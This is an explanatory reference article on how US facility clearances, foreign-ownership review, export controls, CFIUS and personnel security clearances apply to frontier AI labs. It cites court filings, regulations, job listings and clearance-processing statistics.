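# Facility clearances, foreign-ownership rules and export controls for AI labs

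## What do clearances, foreign-ownership rules and export controls each cover?

When a private company does secret work for the United States government, the government checks the company and the people who will see the secrets, and it limits what a foreign owner can learn or decide. Export controls are a separate body of law that restricts which foreigners may receive sensitive technology, even if the technology is not secret and the government is not a customer. A government committee can also examine a foreign investment in an American business, and the president can block it.

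Officials wrote many of the rules on clearances, foreign ownership and exports for the defence industry, but they now also apply to frontier AI labs, the few companies that train the most capable AI models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, stated in a March 2026 court complaint that it holds a facility clearance, the government's finding that a company may have access to classified information. In June 2026, an export order cut off Anthropic's foreign employees from two of the company's models. These rules apply in different circumstances, and different agencies administer them.

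| Regime | What it protects | What triggers it | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Industrial Security Program (NISP) | Classified information in private hands | A contract that requires access to classified information | Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), for most contractors |
| Review for foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) | The same information, against foreign owners, lenders and partners | A foreign interest in a company that holds or seeks a clearance | DCSA, for most contractors |
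| International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) | Military technology | An item, service or data on the US Munitions List | State Department |
| Export Administration Regulations (EAR) | Civilian and dual-use technology | The item itself, its destination and its user | Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) |
| Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) | National security, when foreigners invest | A foreign investment | Committee chaired by the Treasury |

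### Classified work

The NISP sets the terms on which private companies may handle classified information. DCSA, a Pentagon agency, runs it for the Pentagon and 35 other federal agencies and oversees about 12,500 cleared facilities, according to its *National Industrial Security Program Oversight*. The binding rules are in 32 CFR Part 117, available in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition of federal regulations, as *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020). However, the Department of Energy keeps authority over nuclear weapons data, and the Director of National Intelligence keeps authority over intelligence sources and methods.

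Only the president, the vice president, agency heads and officials they designate can make the initial decision to classify information. They choose among three levels according to the harm a leak could reasonably cause. Confidential information could cause damage to national security, Secret information serious damage, and Top Secret information exceptionally grave damage. The official making this judgement must be able to identify or describe the damage. Some information carries restrictions beyond its level. Information about intelligence sources and methods is handled as "sensitive compartmented information", and especially sensitive projects are run as "special access programs". A Top Secret clearance does not by itself give access to either. The law defines nuclear weapons data by subject instead. "Restricted Data" means all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons,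 except what the government has removed from the category.

A lab cannot classify its own model weights (the numbers learned in training, which let whoever holds them run the model without its developer), and weights do not become classified just because they are valuable or dangerous. Contractors can only classify derivatively, by carrying over existing markings when they restate classified material or generate it in new form. A model trained on Secret documents would presumably be derivatively classified, since its weights and answers could both carry the documents' content, but the definition of derivative classification doesn't specifically mention models.

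A classified contract triggers these requirements. The term covers any contract, licence, agreement or grant that requires a company's staff to have access to classified information, even if the contract document itself is unclassified, and it applies from the bidding stage. "Access" means the ability and opportunity to learn the information, so an engineer who only maintains the servers may count if nobody can practicably keep the classified work on the screens out of sight. By the same definition, a lab that licensed a model to an agency to run on the agency's own classified computers would need no clearance, as long as no lab employee could see the inputs or outputs.

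If a contract requires access to classified information, agencies may award it only to a company with an active facility clearance, according to the guidance for contracting staff in the Department of Commerce's *Industrial Security Program*. A company cannot apply for a clearance itself, so a government agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor it.

Despite its name, a facility clearance is a finding about a company as a legal entity, up to a stated level. The company needs a separate approval to keep classified material on its premises. A personnel clearance is a finding about one individual. An employee may see a Secret document only if the company and the employee both have clearances at Secret or above, the employee has signed a nondisclosure agreement, and the work requires that particular document (the "need to know"). A researcher who arrives at an uncleared lab with a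 Top Secret clearance from an earlier job cannot do classified work there. Even at a cleared lab, most staff may have no clearance. The eCFR text requires companies to request as few clearances as they can and forbids them to build up a reserve of cleared employees.

### Foreign power over a cleared company

FOCI review falls under the same regulation and protects the same information. It addresses the risk that someone abroad could use a legitimate position in the company, such as a block of shares or a board seat, to obtain that information. A company is under FOCI when a foreign interest has the power to direct or decide matters of its management or operations in a way that could expose classified information or harm the performance of a classified contract. The power can be direct or indirect, and DCSA's *Entity Vetting, Facility Clearances & FOCI* states that it counts whether or not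 anyone has used it.

That test has no percentage threshold. A foreign majority owner will raise the question of foreign control or influence, and a small passive shareholder may not. For cases in between, the factors DCSA weighs include the size and source of the stake, any ownership by a foreign government, the record of espionage against American targets, the company's own record of unauthorised technology transfers, and the sensitivity of the information it would see. A foreign lender or a large foreign customer can also have influence, so the disclosure form, the SF 328, covers debts, contracts and income as well as owners and directors.

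"Foreign interest" covers foreign governments, companies organised under foreign law, and any individual who is not a US citizen or national. Under this rule, a lab founder with a green card is a foreign interest even after living in California for fifteen years.

The regulation's FOCI section begins with a statement that foreign investment is welcome because it supports American industry. A company under FOCI can still get a clearance if it accepts measures that satisfy DCSA, usually a board resolution or an agreement with the government that limits what the foreign owner can decide or see. A company applying for its first clearance is ineligible until those measures are in place.

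For now, FOCI review follows from a clearance, so a lab without classified work has little reason to think about it. In May 2026 the Pentagon proposed extending FOCI disclosure and mitigation to its contracts above $5 million, classified or not. The proposed rule, published in the government's daily journal of rules, the Federal Register (2026), would bar contracting officers from awarding or modifying a contract or exercising an option unless DCSA's system lists the company as eligible. If the Pentagon found a risk that could be mitigated, the company would have 90 days from the award to put measures in place. The Pentagon estimated that the change could affect 37,740 companies, including losing bidders and subcontractors, about three times the number of facilities DCSA now oversees. Comments closed on 6 July, and the law firm Covington expected a final rule before the end of the year (*Proposed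 Rule Issued to Implement Expanded FOCI Disclosure and Risk Mitigation Requirements*, 2026).

That proposal exempts commercial products and services, which matters a lot for AI labs because a subscription to a model that any business can buy looks like a commercial service. But the exemption doesn't apply if a senior Pentagon official decides that a contract puts national security at risk because of sensitive data, systems or processes. An official could plausibly decide that about a contract for a frontier model. The Pentagon had not yet chosen the official when it published the proposal.

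### Controlled technology

Export controls can apply even without a contract or a government customer. Whether they apply depends on what the technology is, where it is going and who will receive it. Showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export", which the law treats like sending it abroad.

The State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls runs the ITAR, which cover the weapons and other military items on the US Munitions List. They also cover "technical data", which eCFR's *Technical data* defines as information required to design, develop, make, operate, repair or modify such an item, including blueprints, plans and instructions. Helping a foreign person design or use a defence article is itself a controlled service, wherever the help takes place. Two limits matter for a company that mostly deals in information.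 The ITAR do not cover information in the public domain, according to eCFR's *Licenses for the Export of Technical Data and Classified Defense Articles* (1993). The term "defence article" also excludes basic marketing information and general system descriptions, according to the ITAR text on Stony Brook University's *Where are complete versions of the ITAR and USML available?*

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover nearly everything else. According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the EAR apply to all items in the United States and all US-origin items anywhere in the world, with some exclusions. The exclusions include published information and software, the results of fundamental research, and items that another agency, such as the State Department, exclusively controls.

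An item that is "subject to the EAR" falls under BIS's jurisdiction, but exporting it doesn't necessarily require a licence. That depends mainly on whether the item is on the Commerce Control List, and also on the destination, the recipient and the use. Items that are subject to the EAR but not on the list are classed as EAR99, and many of them need no licence for most destinations. A model can therefore be "subject to export control" with almost no practical effect.

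Export law also defines "foreign" differently. A foreign person is someone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident, or a protected refugee or asylee. The California founder with the green card is a foreign interest for FOCI purposes, but may receive export-controlled technology just as a citizen may. The founder could not ordinarily get a personnel clearance, however, because the NISP reserves those for citizens and its rare exceptions go no higher than Secret.

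### Foreign investment

CFIUS and FOCI reviews both concern foreign money, but CFIUS reviews an investment, while DCSA reviews a contractor and keeps reviewing it for as long as it is cleared. CFIUS has nine members, including the secretaries of State, Defense and Commerce, and is chaired by the Treasury secretary. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026), CFIUS can review deals that could give a foreigner control of an American business, some minority stakes in businesses with critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, and certain land purchases.

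Notifying the committee is voluntary for most investors, but it can review a deal they don't report at any later date, so they have a strong reason to file. In 2025 the committee reviewed 347 filings and imposed conditions in 25 cases. Presidents have ordered outright prohibition only 11 times since 1990.

Notifying CFIUS is mandatory in some cases, including certain investments in a business whose critical technology needs an export licence. If BIS adds a kind of AI technology to its control list, a lab's next foreign investor could therefore have to file with CFIUS, even if the lab has never exported anything.

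### Where a frontier lab meets these rules

*Artificial Intelligence and the Landscape of US National Security Law*, a 2024 white paper by the law firm Steptoe, warns that national security laws can apply to AI with no clear connection to national security. A frontier lab's most valuable asset is its model weights, which someone can copy to another country in an afternoon. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) probably cover those weights by default if the lab keeps them unpublished in the United States. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) may review foreign shareholders when they buy in, and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) may review them if the lab wants classified work. Each time a foreign researcher opens a controlled file, that access may count as a deemed export.

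A lab that sends controlled technology to its own London office is exporting it, even though the technology never leaves the company. The London office could not hold a facility clearance, because the NISP requires a cleared entity to be organised under American law and located in the United States. A lab that sells its models worldwide may also have to disclose its contracts with foreign customers, and their payments, on the SF 328.

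Still, a lab can fall under one of these regimes and none of the others. A private aerospace company might pay a small Texas lab, with American shareholders and no government customers, to train a model on unclassified drawings of a missile on the Munitions List. The drawings are technical data, so the ITAR apply. Nobody at the lab needs a clearance, because the work involves no classified information. DCSA has no cleared company to examine for FOCI, and CFIUS has no foreign investment to review. But if the lab hires a French engineer on a work visa, it will normally need the State Department's authorisation to show her the drawings until she gets a green card.

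## How does an AI lab get and keep a facility clearance?

A company can't apply for its own facility clearance, so an AI lab that wants to do classified work first has to find a sponsor, such as an agency that wants a model trained on its classified records or a cleared contractor that wants the lab as a subcontractor. The sponsor can put the lab forward while companies are still bidding if the bidders need to see classified material.

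The sponsor also has to show that the lab needs the access. DCSA rejects requests that have no obvious need, according to Jones's *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a July 2026 guide on the recruitment site ClearedJobs.Net. A contract that only requires background checks or entry to a military base doesn't establish that need. So a lab can't get a clearance based on a contract to sell the Pentagon a chatbot for unclassified office work, however large the contract is.

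### The eligibility tests

eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* lists nine conditions for a clearance. Some are matters of fact. The company must be organised under American law, be located in the United States, have a record of lawful business dealings, and employ enough cleared people to run its security programme. A lab incorporated in Delaware with its head office in San Francisco should have little trouble with most of these.

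DCSA has a lot of discretion in judging the other two conditions. The company must not be under foreign ownership, control or influence to a degree that makes a clearance inconsistent with the national interest, and it must not pose an unacceptable risk to national security. All the conditions still apply after DCSA grants the clearance, so a lab that passed easily can fail after a new funding round or a change of leadership.

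An agency can request a limited clearance for a company, which covers one narrowly defined contract and only that agency's classified information. The agency has to describe a compelling need and formally accept the risk. The company still has to meet the ordinary conditions.

### The people at the top

Every cleared company needs three security officials, and each must hold a personnel clearance at the level of the company's own clearance. They must be US citizens except in exceptional circumstances. eCFR's *Procedures* set out what each one does:

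- The senior management official stays fully informed about the company's classified operations, makes decisions in light of classified threat reports, and answers for the whole security system.
- The facility security officer supervises the day-to-day protection of classified information.
- The insider threat program senior official runs the programme for spotting employees who might leak or steal it.

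One person can hold more than one of these jobs. A company that processes classified information on its own computers also needs a cleared manager for the security of those systems.

A lab can hire a facility security officer from a defence contractor. The senior management official is harder to find, because this person must stay accountable for the facility's management and operations and can't delegate that accountability to a subordinate. At a lab organised as a single company, this is probably the chief executive. A chief executive who isn't a citizen, or who can't get a clearance, could delay or block the whole company's clearance.

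These three officials are the core of what the rules call key management personnel. The term also covers other officials who hold a majority interest or stock in the company, or who can influence its management or classified work, even indirectly. At a frontier lab, these could include outside directors, founders with special voting rights, and perhaps the trustees of a body that appoints the board.

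DCSA can require each person on the longer list to get a clearance, or it can let the company formally exclude them from classified information. To exclude someone, the board adopts a resolution, worded as the regulation prescribes, and sends DCSA a copy. The resolution affirms that the person will not need or have access to classified information, that the company can effectively keep them from it, and that their position would not let them adversely affect how the company carries out classified contracts.

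That second statement matters more for AI labs than the first. A board can plausibly make it about an investor's nominee who holds one of nine seats. The board would find it much harder to make about a founder who controls most of the votes, since that founder could replace the managers who run the classified work. A board can also exclude someone from only the higher levels, so that a director with a Secret clearance is excluded from Top Secret contracts.

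Companies can be excluded in the same way as people. If a lab has a parent company, DCSA processes the two separately, and a parent that needs a clearance must hold one at least as high as its subsidiary's. But according to CustomsMobile's copy of a companion regulation, 32 CFR Part 2004, the agency may exclude the parent instead of clearing it when the subsidiary will do all the classified work. Some companies set up a separate subsidiary for government business with this in mind.

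If a cleared lab replaces its chief executive, the new one can be temporarily excluded while their personnel clearance is pending, provided that a cleared employee can carry out the role's security duties. The regulation does not allow this for the facility security officer or the insider threat official, so a lab would be wise to have a cleared deputy for both.

### Filing and waiting

Once DCSA accepts the sponsorship, it sends the company a welcome email, and two deadlines run from that date. Jones reports that the company must file its governance documents and forms by day 20, and its key managers' investigation requests and fingerprints by day 45. Both deadlines include weekends and holidays. The package includes the SF 328 and a chart that traces the company's ownership up to whoever controls the ultimate parent.

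DCSA then assigns an industrial security representative, who reviews the package and holds an orientation meeting, as Cooley GO's *Facility Security Clearance Basics* explains. The agency checks the company for threats and negotiates any measures needed to address foreign ownership. The company also signs DD Form 441, a security agreement with the government that binds it to the programme's rules. In a briefing for small businesses, DCSA (2024) put about 80% of cases in a simple tier and the other 20% in a tier for complex companies or those with signs of risk. A frontier lab with large foreign shareholders would almost certainly be in the second tier.

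Most companies get the paperwork wrong the first time. DCSA handles roughly 1,500 to 1,700 packages a year and returns 67% of them as incomplete, according to December 2025 figures that Jones cites. Common faults include ownership charts that show staff instead of companies and vague answers about foreign contracts. DCSA's *Updated Sponsorship and Facility Clearance Package Submission Procedures* (2023) set stricter rules for repeat mistakes. If a company resubmits its package with the same defects, the agency discontinues the package, although the sponsorship survives.

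The 20-day deadline looks especially tight for a lab with customers worldwide. In March 2026 an industry representative told NISPPAC (2026), the committee of officials and contractors that advises on the NISP, that answering a single SF 328 question about agreements with foreign persons can take months of internal coordination. Such a lab would have to start gathering its answers well before anyone sponsors it.

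DCSA publishes no average processing time. According to Jones, the agency issued 1,132 facility clearances in fiscal 2025 and had 247 cases pending, down from 307 and 482 in earlier counts. A lab can't tell from the number of pending cases how long its own will take.

In June 2026 DCSA (2026) set much faster targets. It aims to finish vetting within 14 calendar days of receiving a package in 90% of cases and within 30 days in the rest, and to have companies carry out any required mitigation within 45 days on average. The targets are for a new computer system that DCSA wants fully running by the end of fiscal 2027, but Jones reports that the system's facility-clearance module is not due until fiscal 2028.

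Even if the review of the company is very fast, the company may still have to wait for its managers to get their clearances. In the last quarter of fiscal 2025, a Secret personnel case took 109 days from end to end and a Top Secret case took 220, according to *How to Sponsor an Employee for a Clearance*, another ClearedJobs.Net guide. If a lab's chief executive starts with no clearance and the contract is Top Secret, the wait will probably be more than half a year.

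DCSA can shorten the wait by granting an interim facility clearance at its sole discretion. Its 2021 handbook, as Jones summarises it, requires key managers with clearances at the interim level, a completed orientation, and no unmitigated foreign ownership. Labs with big foreign investors face the longest reviews and, because of the ownership condition, are also the least likely to get an interim clearance.

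### Keeping classified material on site

A facility clearance by itself lets a lab's cleared employees see classified information elsewhere, such as at an agency's office or another contractor's secure site. GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026), an audit by Congress's investigative office, describes about 8,000 "access elsewhere" facilities, which have only this kind of access. This arrangement could suit a lab whose engineers install and adjust a model on an agency's own classified network.

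It would not suit a lab that wanted to train a model on classified data in its own data centre. That lab would need DCSA to approve its ability to safeguard the material as well as its eligibility to see it, and would need government authorisation for the computers. In March 2026 DCSA told NISPPAC that it took an average of 64 days to assess and authorise a classified system. An industry representative at the same meeting said that accrediting a secure facility takes 12 to 18 months, during which an AI lab may release several models.

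Congress has tried to make this easier for small companies and universities. The 2025 defence authorisation act created a pilot programme that lets them do Secret and Top Secret work on a service provider's systems instead of building their own. A small AI company could use this to run or fine-tune a model. It probably wouldn't cover a frontier training run, which needs far more computing power than a shared classified service is likely to offer.

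Holding classified material also creates a risk of "data spills", in which classified information ends up on an unclassified system. Most of the 815 security violations that GAO counted for fiscal 2025 came from contractors' own reports and involved spills. The agency that owns the data decides whether the contractor may clean the affected drives or must destroy them. If someone at a lab copied a Secret document into an unclassified training set, the agency could order the lab to destroy a lot of expensive storage.

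### Staying cleared

The clearance has no expiry date, but the company has continuing duties while it holds one. It must report changes that could affect its eligibility, including changes among its key managers, and it has 30 days to report a significant change in foreign ownership, control or influence. Industry representatives asked DCSA in March for more time. A lab that raises money often may therefore have to report new foreign investors to DCSA quickly.

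The company must also report suspicious contacts, such as an outsider's attempt to get classified information from an employee, and any adverse information about its cleared staff. GAO found that reporting failures made up 13% of the 1,032 security weaknesses open in September 2025. Weak procedures and missing training were more common, so keeping a clearance involves a lot of routine administrative work.

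The insider-threat programme involves more of the company. It gathers and connects information that could point to an employee who is a risk, including information from personnel and cybersecurity files as well as security files. A lab that worries about the theft of its model weights may already monitor staff in some of these ways, but under the NISP it must report what it finds to the government and can't drop the programme just because employees object.

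Each year the company inspects itself and writes a formal report. The senior management official then certifies to DCSA in writing that the inspection took place, that the other key managers have heard the results, and that the company has corrected any problems it found.

DCSA also carries out its own reviews. It usually gives notice but doesn't have to, and its inspectors may examine any area the contractor controls, not only the rooms where classified work happens. When federal agencies investigate an employee, the company must hand over relevant personnel records on request and arrange private interviews with staff during working hours.

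In practice, DCSA inspects many companies less often than it should. Pentagon guidance sets a baseline of one review every 12 or 18 months, and DCSA completed 4,634 reviews in fiscal 2025. HSToday's *GAO*, a summary of the audit, reports that DCSA carries out less than 40% of required inspections. Jones calculates about 49% from the agency's budget documents, using the 9,370 facilities that need an annual assessment. DCSA officials told GAO that they find 1.5 to 2.5 times more vulnerabilities for every year a review is late.

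A frontier lab probably shouldn't assume DCSA will overlook it, because it could easily belong to two groups that DCSA's guidance names as reasons to bring a review forward. One is facilities with high-priority technologies that foreign adversaries target, which the guidance lists as a main risk. The other is companies with foreign ownership or influence that have gone more than 18 months without a review.

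### Losing a clearance

DCSA can act against a clearance in stages. The milder step is invalidation, which stops the company from bidding on or winning new classified contracts. The company can continue work on existing contracts if the customer agency agrees. DCSA may invalidate a clearance if a security review finds serious weaknesses or a key manager loses their clearance. A cleared company that comes under foreign ownership, control or influence also becomes ineligible until it has measures in place that satisfy DCSA.

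DCSA can revoke the clearance of a company that is unable or unwilling to protect classified information, or that can't comply with the rules, but it very rarely does. Out of more than 12,500 cleared facilities, it invalidated 24 clearances in fiscal 2025 and revoked none, according to the budget figures in Jones. The agency seems to strongly prefer getting a contractor to fix a problem over revoking its clearance. Late and missing inspections may also keep the numbers down, because DCSA can't act on problems it hasn't found.

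The more realistic danger for an AI lab may be administrative termination, which doesn't require wrongdoing. After coordinating with the agencies involved, DCSA can end a clearance because the company no longer needs access to classified information. A lab that lost its classified contracts after a dispute with its government customers would no longer have that need. A lab can also request termination if it decides the classified work isn't worth the burden.

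If a company's facility clearance is terminated or revoked, it must return all its classified material or dispose of it as DCSA instructs. If a lab had trained a model on classified documents, this material would presumably include the model's weights.

### Which labs have one?

Outsiders can't easily tell which labs have a clearance. The NISP rules forbid a company to use its facility clearance for advertising or promotion, so a lab's silence is weak evidence either way. Having a model on a classified network doesn't prove that a lab is cleared either, since the lab's own staff may have no access there. Court papers are one of the more useful places to look. Job advertisements are another, because the rules let a company advertise jobs that require a personnel clearance.

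Anthropic's position is the clearest. It filed its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) on 9 March in its dispute with the government over being labelled a supply-chain risk. The complaint states that the Pentagon had approved a facility clearance for the company and continued to maintain it, and that many of its employees had personnel clearances for classified work. The passage on clearances doesn't give the facility clearance's level or mention any approval to store classified material.

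Anthropic's claim that it received a facility clearance comes from its own account in a lawsuit, and it helps the company's case. But Anthropic would have been very foolish to invent it, because the Pentagon, the first defendant named in the suit, could have checked its own records within minutes. Anthropic argued that it could not have received the clearance if the government had found it to be a supply-chain risk. The regulation gives this argument some support, since a company that poses an unacceptable risk to national security cannot get or keep a clearance.

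The evidence on OpenAI is less direct and comes from job advertisements. OpenAI's *Industrial Security Lead* describes a job helping to build an industrial security programme in San Francisco and Washington. The work includes classified facilities, insider-threat monitoring and federal inspections. Applicants need expert knowledge of 32 CFR Part 117, experience as a facility security officer or in a similar post, and an active Top Secret clearance with access to intelligence information. Another version, OpenAI's *Industrial Security Lead, Washington DC*, appeared on the job site Monster.

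A company is unlikely to hire for that job unless it has classified work or expects to get some. The advertisement doesn't mention a clearance held by OpenAI itself. The listed duties would fit a lab that already held a facility clearance and needed more staff to maintain it, or equally one that had found a sponsor and was still preparing its premises and paperwork.

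## Which lab employees would need a personal clearance?

Most employees of a cleared lab would not need a personnel clearance. Apart from the key managers, the lab clears only people who need classified information to do their part of a classified contract. An engineer who maintains a model on an intelligence agency's network would probably need a clearance, and so would a researcher who fine-tunes a model on Secret reports. The people who train the lab's general model or run its consumer app would not. If the lab trained that model on classified data, though, everyone who handled the weights would presumably need a clearance.

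Under the need-to-know rule, an engineer cleared for a navy contract can't look at a colleague's air force files and could lose the clearance for trying. Researchers who are used to reading each other's code and results may have to adjust.

### From job offer to access

An employee can't apply for a clearance alone. The lab must decide that the employee's access is essential to a classified contract and then ask the government to investigate them. According to the eCFR text, the lab can also request an investigation of a recruit who has accepted a written offer and will start within 45 days of getting the clearance.

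The employee shows proof of citizenship, gives fingerprints and fills in the SF 86, a long questionnaire about their background. The lab's facility security officer reviews the answers only to check that they are complete. The officer can't share them within the company or use them for anything else, so a manager shouldn't learn from the form that a researcher has debts or used to take drugs.

Investigators then check records and conduct any interviews they need. The investigation is more demanding for Top Secret than for Secret, and some agencies also require a polygraph test. A government adjudicator then decides whether the person is an acceptable risk. If so, the employee signs a nondisclosure agreement with the government and can start work. Access to intelligence sources, special access programs or nuclear weapons data requires a further decision by the agency responsible for each.

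The checks continue for as long as the person stays cleared. The government used to reinvestigate people periodically, but DCSA stopped offering those reinvestigations in June 2026, with a few exceptions, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body in charge of vetting reform. "Continuous vetting" replaces them with automated record checks that alert officials to possible problems. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment and news site for cleared workers, reports that about 984,000 industry employees are enrolled, while ExecutiveGov reports 948,000, so one of them may have swapped two digits. An unresolved alert can stop an employee from moving to a new contract, and companies complain that DCSA doesn't give them a reliable date for resolving one.

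Cleared employees also have to report information about themselves, including foreign travel. The Federal Register (2020) notice that put the NISP's rules into regulation extended the government's self-reporting requirements to all cleared contractor staff. For example, a cleared researcher who travels to a machine-learning conference in Vienna would have to tell the security office.

A lab can save time by hiring people who already have clearances. Agencies must normally accept an existing clearance if the earlier investigation was thorough enough, and DCSA takes about two days to approve such transfers within the Pentagon, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). But it is hard to find people who have both a clearance and the skills to work on a frontier model.

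### What adjudicators look for

Adjudicators apply the 13 guidelines in the *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issued as Security Executive Agent Directive 4. The directive tells them to weigh the whole person, favourable and unfavourable facts together, and to resolve any doubt in favour of national security. Few of the listed problems lead to automatic refusal, but one serious problem can be enough to deny a clearance. Five of the guidelines seem especially likely to matter for lab staff.

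**Foreign influence** is the concern that someone abroad could pressure or persuade the employee, or that the employee has divided loyalties. Relatives, friends and business associates in other countries can raise it, as can large foreign investments. So can living with someone who creates a heightened risk of foreign pressure, whatever that person's citizenship. This could matter for researchers in shared houses in San Francisco. The country makes a big difference. An adjudicator will probably worry much more about parents in China, whose government is known for seeking American technology, than about parents in Canada.

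Foreign ties are less worrying if contact is casual and infrequent, if foreign investments are too small or routine to give anyone leverage over the employee, or if the employee has such deep roots in the United States that they would clearly put American interests first. Promptly reporting approaches from foreigners also helps. In a case from the Department of Defense (2017), an applicant with ties to Afghanistan asked for a hearing and won access to sensitive information. The information was not classified, but the case was decided under the same guideline.

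**Foreign preference.** The concern is that the employee favours another country over the United States. Neither dual citizenship nor using the rights that come with it is disqualifying by itself. ClearanceJobs' *New dual citizenship guideline security clearance eligibility* (2017) called the revision of this guideline the only major change from the previous criteria. An employee can raise the concern by hiding a foreign passport, entering or leaving the country without an American one, taking a job with a foreign government, or applying for another citizenship. They can answer it by showing that the second citizenship came from birth or parentage, or that they exercised its privileges before becoming a US citizen. They can also offer to give up a citizenship that conflicts with US interests.

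**Finances.** Adjudicators worry that someone with debts they can't pay might sell secrets, or that debts and unpaid taxes show poor self-control. Debts can be excused if they came from illness, divorce or a lost job and the person acted responsibly, or if the person is making a serious effort to repay. Adjudicators also worry that unexplained wealth might come from crime or espionage. Lab employees with valuable shares may become rich suddenly, but records of a legal share sale should explain the money.

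**Drug use.** Using illegal drugs or misusing prescription drugs raises doubts about a person's judgement and willingness to follow rules. Past use matters less with time, especially if the person has stopped seeing drug-using friends and signs a statement promising to abstain. But federal law forbids agencies to clear anyone who currently uses a controlled substance unlawfully, and no official can waive that ban. The directive uses the federal list of controlled substances, so cannabis counts even for an engineer in California, where state law allows it. Lying about drug use on the form, including by deliberately leaving it out, is a separate concern under the guideline on personal conduct.

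**Outside activities.** A second job or voluntary role could conflict with the employee's duty to protect secrets. The guideline covers service to any foreign government, organisation or individual, and to any organisation, including an American one, that analyses or publishes material on intelligence, defence, foreign affairs or protected technology. Many AI policy institutes would fit the latter description. A researcher who advises one without pay may still qualify for a clearance if the security office finds no conflict, or if the researcher stops when told there is one.

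An adjudicator who still has concerns can recommend approval with conditions, such as extra monitoring or regular financial statements. If the government refuses someone a clearance, they can ask for a review, but the directive doesn't give them a right to challenge the decision in court.

### Employees who aren't citizens

Only US citizens, including naturalised citizens, can get a personnel clearance. Non-citizens, including permanent residents, can get only a "limited access authorisation". DCSA can grant one to a non-citizen with unique or unusual skills that a specific government contract urgently needs, if no cleared or clearable citizen is readily available. A senior official at the customer agency must approve it. The authorisation covers only specified information that the government has already cleared for release to the person's home country. It cannot cover Top Secret information,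 intelligence, nuclear weapons data or secrets about government communications security.

A British expert on a rare kind of model failure might qualify for access to a Secret military project. But the authorisation would be useless for most work with intelligence agencies, and it would almost certainly give a Chinese citizen no access, since the United States is very unlikely to have approved the information for release to China. A lab couldn't use these authorisations to clear a whole team of foreign researchers, so it would need to staff the classified project with citizens and keep everyone else away from it.

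### How long it takes

The latest industry averages are about six and a half months for a Secret clearance and eight months for Top Secret, according to a ClearanceJobs report from a NISPPAC meeting.

| Stage | Secret (days) | Top Secret (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 21 | 20 |
| Investigation | 59 | 97 |
| Adjudication | 117 | 126 |
| Total | 197 | 243 |

Adjudication now takes longer than the investigation at both levels, so a lab shouldn't promise a customer a start date just because investigators have finished with an employee.

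These numbers look worse than earlier ones partly because DCSA has changed how it counts. It used to report only the fastest 90% of cases. By that measure, contractors waited 156 days for Secret and 227 for Top Secret in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, according to ClearanceJobs' *How long does it take to get a clearance* (2026). ClearedJobs.Net's shorter times for late fiscal 2025 match the Performance Accountability Council's government-wide series, so they may understate the wait at a private lab. GAO has also found the official timeliness data too unreliable for proper oversight, so all these figures are best treated as approximate.

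In *Overbaugh Written Statement*, Overbaugh (2026), then DCSA's acting director, told Congress that the backlog of pending investigations fell from a peak of 725,000 in April 2018 to about 100,000 by January 2026. It then rose to over 152,000 in the third quarter of the fiscal year, according to the Performance Accountability Council's supplemental metrics. The council's main report for the same quarter appears to show about 121,000, and neither document explains the difference. The council attributes the growth to more requests from the military and other agencies, and to continuous-vetting alerts that investigators have to follow up.

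DCSA is using AI to speed up the work. DiMolfetta (2026), in *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*, quoted an agency official who described giving AI "little tiny decisions" and passing the results up to a human. Given the averages above, "months to hours" can't describe a whole clearance. But the fastest 90% of initial high-risk investigations, the kind a Top Secret clearance needs, took 67 days in the third quarter, down from 157 three quarters earlier. The council credits DCSA's reforms in general for the improvement, so it's hard to tell how much AI contributed.

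An employee may be able to start sooner with temporary eligibility, formerly called an interim clearance. Overbaugh said DCSA was expanding its use for Secret positions, with automated rules to identify eligible people. The government can grant it only if nothing adverse has come up, and it normally lasts at most a year. A temporary Secret clearance doesn't give access to nuclear weapons data, so it wouldn't help someone hired to test a model's answers about bomb design. Non-citizens can't get temporary eligibility.

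### Chief executives with foreign dealings

A chief executive who needs a clearance faces the same guidelines as an engineer, but usually has many more foreign contacts to explain. The head of a frontier lab may meet foreign ministers, negotiate with foreign state investors and open offices abroad. None of this disqualifies an applicant by itself. Under the guideline on foreign influence, contacts are less of a concern if they are on US government business or if the person has promptly followed the reporting rules.

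Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and founded the AI lab xAI, held a Top Secret clearance. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that he and SpaceX had repeatedly failed to meet federal reporting requirements, including by leaving out some details of his meetings with foreign leaders. The newspaper, which relied on internal documents and people with knowledge of the company, also reported that at least three federal reviews followed and that the Air Force refused him a higher level of access.

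SpaceX continued to do classified work, so an executive's troubles don't necessarily end a company's government business. But a lab whose chief executive had only temporary eligibility would be in a weaker position. If DCSA withdrew that eligibility, the executive couldn't appeal, and the lab would have to remove them from any key post that needs a clearance or lose its own temporary clearance.

### Duties that last for life

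The nondisclosure agreement is between the employee and the government, so leaving the lab doesn't end it. The usual form, Standard Form 312, binds the signer for life unless the government releases them in writing. A former employee who reveals classified information can face prosecution, and the government can claim any money they earned from the disclosure. Signers who are unsure whether something is classified have to check with an authorised official before disclosing it, but the form doesn't require them to submit everything they write for approval.

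People with access to sensitive compartmented information accept a stricter duty. Their agreement, Form 4414, requires them to submit certain writing for government review before they show it to anyone who isn't authorised to see it. This prepublication review covers any writing, including fiction, that contains or claims to contain such information, describes activities that produce it, or might derive from it. The agency is supposed to answer within 30 working days. The duty continues after their access ends.

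Courts have enforced these agreements strictly. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's profits from a book he had published without review, even though the government conceded, for the purposes of the case, that the book contained no classified information.
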